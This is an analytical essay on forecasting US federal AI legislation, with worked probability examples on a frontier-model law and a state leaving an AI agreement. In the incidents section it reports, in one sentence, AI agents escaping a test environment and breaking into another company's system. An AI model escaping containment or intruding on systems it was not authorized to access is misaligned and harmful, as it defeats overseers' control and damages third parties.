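Polls have so far predicted federal AI laws poorly. Just before the midterms, a campaign group, the Alliance for Secure AI, polled voters and found that 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The group has an interest in that result, but a Reuters poll in October also found that most voters wanted new rules. Congress had done very little. In September the Senate blocked a bill requiring AI developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down. The law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks selected federal AI bills, listed only one as enacted by 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent and places no duty on the developers of frontier models.

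Public support is a weak signal because bills that pass and bills that fail both tend to have it. Public attention may help a little more. In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), Sarah Binder measured how often Congress left issues unresolved between 1947 and 2012, using New York Times editorials to decide which issues mattered. About 54% of issues stalled if the editorials mentioned them once in a Congress, against about 43% if they mentioned them five or more times. The odds of action were about 1.6 times as high for the most prominent issues, though the margins of error overlap. For a law with a 5% chance of passing, that ratio would raise the chance to just under 8%.

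Public opinion also seems to have less influence on what a law contains than on whether legislators take up the subject. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state AI bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed, while modest bills that matched what companies already did became law. Forecasters should therefore assign a higher probability to the passage of any AI law than to the passage of one that changes developers' behaviour.

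The failures may be a poor guide to what future Congresses will do. They happened under a Republican Congress that preferred to promote AI, and public opinion may affect legislation by changing who sits in Congress. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Democrats plan bills on independent testing and companies' liability. It also quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, who thinks the probability of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate". Mills doesn't give a number, and the same story describes steep odds against legislation while Trump is president.

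### What is new about these forecasts

Published forecasts may change the decisions they predict. In October 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a cryptocurrency markets bill becoming law at 5%, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026) told investors that anyone counting on the bill was betting against the odds. Lobbyists who read that might reasonably spend their money elsewhere, which would make the bill less likely to pass and the low price more accurate.

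A published forecast can change the chance that a law passes. Let f(p) be that chance once everyone has seen a forecast of p. The forecast can be calibrated only if f(p) = p. Suppose a high forecast alarms the industry into lobbying harder, so that f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p. Publishing 50% then makes the true chance 30%, and the only calibrated forecast is about 36%. Suppose instead that wavering senators join whichever side looks likely to win, so that the chance is 80% if the published forecast is above 50% and 20% if it is below. Then 20% and 80% are both correct forecasts, and studying the bill further can't show which to publish. Someone who pushed a thin market from 40% to 60% could raise the chance of passage from 20% to 80%. These functions are invented, and senators probably pay far more attention to their party leaders than to a contract with 597 traders, so the effect today should be small.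 It would grow if officials came to rely on such prices.

A forecast that helps prevent the event it warns about can get a worse score than a 50% guess. If a 60% forecast of a treaty's collapse prompts negotiations that save the treaty, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.36, whereas a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 (lower is better).

Insiders can trade on political decisions. Fortune (2026) reported in March that some traders seemed to have profited from knowing in advance where Trump would order strikes. In November the Senate passed a bill that would ban contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, an individual's death and US military operations. It was the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*). None of those categories would include contracts on an ordinary AI law. But the AI safety contract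 had only $13,492 available to trade against, according to the site that republishes Polymarket's data, so an aide who knew the outcome could win little and might end their career. A steady price on that contract is therefore only weak evidence that insiders know nothing.

An incident can also lead to new rules, and can make action more likely than the status quo. Binder counted 35 prominent issues in the Congress of 2001–02, eight of which arose from the September 11 attacks. Congress acted on all eight, while about 12 of the other 27 stalled. Smaller incidents have had less effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of the House soon wrote a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, but no federal law had followed by mid-November. Forecasters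 should therefore estimate the chance of a very large incident separately, and expect ordinary incidents to lead mainly to bills rather than laws.

Finally, base rates drawn from AI's own history go out of date quickly. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* ended with a crowd forecast of 1% for a binding federal AI law before 2026, and none passed. That 1% is a poor starting point for 2027, after the review order, the incidents of 2026 and a change of control in Congress. Figures on how often Congress resolves major disputes are older, but Congress changes more slowly than AI does.

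### A worked example: a US law on frontier models

As of early December 2026, what is the chance that a US law binding the developers of the most capable AI models will be in force by 31 December 2027?

The resolution criteria come first. The question resolves as yes if a federal statute places at least one binding duty on those developers, such as mandatory testing, and that duty has taken effect by the deadline. As in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's rules, executive orders, voluntary guidelines, research funding and general technology laws don't count. Signing a law isn't enough, because its duties may take effect later. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, gave online platforms a year to set up the removal process it requires.

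Binder's measure of how often Congress acts on major issues gives a better base rate than LegiScan's 2.2% for a single bill, because Congress has dozens of AI bills to choose from. Rival bills depend on the same votes, so it would also be wrong to treat 40 of them as independent, which would give a 60% chance that at least one passes. In the deadlocked Congress of 2011–12, lawmakers acted on 29% of major issues over two years, or 16% for one year at a constant rate. If half of such actions on AI would bind frontier developers, and 60% of those would take effect in time, the base rate is about 5%. The half and the 60% are both illustrative assumptions.

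**The stages.** All the chances in this table are illustrative, and they leave out the president's veto threats, which come in later.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both chambers pass a qualifying bill in time | 30% |
| The president signs it, or lets it become law unsigned after 10 days | 30% |
| Congress overrides the veto, if there is one | 7% |
| The duty takes effect by 31 December 2027 | 60% |

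A bill that passes has a 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.07, or 35%, chance of becoming law. Multiplying this by the probabilities of the first and last steps gives 6%. The last step matters because the easiest way to enact a disputed measure is to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass each year. One such bill is the annual defence bill, which Congress passed over Trump's veto in 2021. It usually becomes law in December, too late for most duties to take effect by the deadline.

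An incident could bypass much of this. The LEAP expert panel's forecasts imply roughly a 3% chance a year of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. If we assume, for illustration, that such an event would have a 50% chance of producing a law in force by the deadline, the total probability would rise from 6% to about 8%.

The median forecast from LEAP's expert panel puts the chance of a restriction on initial AI releases by 2028 at 25%. That forecast covers the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and it includes executive action. If, for illustration, a US statute of the right kind accounted for 40% of that chance, the panel's figure for such a statute would be 10%.

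None of the market prices above is for this exact event. Polymarket's 9% covered 211 days, and the same hazard rate over the 391 days to the end of 2027 gives 16%. The contract also counted limits on how people may use AI, which biases that estimate upward for a law on developers, but the price predates the midterms, which biases it downward. The example leaves the estimate at 16%.

The three forecasts of 8%, 10% and 16% all lie above the base rate of 5%, so each contains some evidence in favour of a law. The pool adds that evidence to the base rate, adjusted for how much of it is the same:

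pooled log odds = L₀ + m × (average log odds of the sources − L₀).

L₀ is the log odds of the base rate, −2.94, and m is the number of independent sources the three forecasts are equivalent to, which falls as their errors become more correlated. The three sources' log odds average −2.10.

| Correlation between errors | Independent sources | Pooled chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 16% |
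| 0.8 | 1.15 | 12% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 11% |

In the first row, careless pooling turns three forecasts, none above 16%, into 40%. Panellists, traders and anyone estimating the stages all read the same news about the same few politicians, so a correlation near 0.8 seems right, which gives a forecast of 12%. The choice of market matters too. According to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, Kalshi had a similar contract at 17% at the same time, on only $7,100 of trading. Using that price would raise the forecast from 12% to 16%.

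*Trump says he'll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats win midterms* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump said before the midterms he would "veto everything" if Democrats won, and predicted that they would come and make a deal after a month or two. A threat against every bill is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose that a president who would reject the AI bill makes such a threat 90% of the time, and one who would accept it does so 60% of the time (both figures are illustrative). The threat then cuts the odds of acceptance by a third, lowering the probability from 30% to 22%. A bill that passes becomes law 28% of the time instead of 35%, and the pooled forecast falls from 12% to about 10%.

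A formal veto threat against this bill should count for much more. If a president who would reject the bill issues such a threat 80% of the time, and one who would accept it does so 15% of the time, the chance of acceptance falls to 7% and the forecast to about 5%. Congress might respond by weakening the bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a chance to pass light-touch rules. That would make a law more likely, but the law might not count for this question.

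### A shorter example: a state leaving an AI agreement

Suppose several governments have signed a binding agreement on AI testing, and any of them can leave after giving 12 months' notice. The question is whether one particular member will have legally left within 24 months. To do so, it must give notice in the first 12 months.

Past treaties suggest a withdrawal rate of about 0.08% a year for an ordinary membership. The rate should be higher for a new agreement on a disputed technology, so a forecast might start at about 1% a year (an illustrative figure).

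If the member's government then threatens to leave, the right comparison is with other threats, about 10% of which end in withdrawal. If, for illustration, half of the governments that withdraw file their notice within a year of the threat, the chance of a notice within that year is 5%. After six months with no notice, the chance of one by the end of the year falls to about 2%.

| Situation | Chance of a legal exit within 24 months |
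|---|---|
| No threat | 1% |
| The government has just threatened to leave | 5% |
| Six months after the threat, no notice | 2% |
| Notice filed within the first 12 months | about 85% (illustrative) |
| Month 13, no notice | close to 0% |

Filing the notice doesn't make the exit certain, since governments sometimes cancel, as the United States did with the Universal Postal Union. A forecast near zero in month 13 also doesn't measure whether the member is still following the rules. A government that wants to train a forbidden model could stop admitting inspectors without filing notice. Many international commitments on AI are declarations with no exit clause, so a government can abandon them without the warning a notice period gives, and the forecaster has to define what counts as leaving.

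### Are such forecasts good enough to act on?

Sceptics have a strong case. In the worked example, the estimate ranges from 11% to 40% depending on a correlation that nobody can measure, and several of the inputs are guesses. A single outcome won't show whether 12% was right. Worse, people can adjust the assumptions to get the number they want. A ministry could defend 5% if it wanted to wait, or 16% if it wanted a bigger budget.

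Planners seldom need a precise number. They only need to know whether the event's probability is higher than the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. An AI company that could draft a testing plan for 2% of the cost of complying in a rush should draft it now, because every forecast in the example is above 2%. None of the forecasts is high enough to justify moving its training abroad, which would cost half as much as complying. The forecasts don't settle choices in between, where the threshold is around 10%, but for those the company can wait for signs such as a scheduled floor vote, a formal veto threat or a bill's passage through one chamber. The resolutions that Hay and Perez tracked became more than seven times as likely to reach the president once one chamber had passed them.

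This reply is convincing for laws and for treaties with a notice period, because the signs usually come months before they take effect. It is much less convincing for executive decisions. When the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, foreign customers had no floor vote or notice period to watch. They could only have prepared in advance, for example by keeping a second supplier, and whether that was worth the money depended mostly on how much a sudden loss of access would hurt them.
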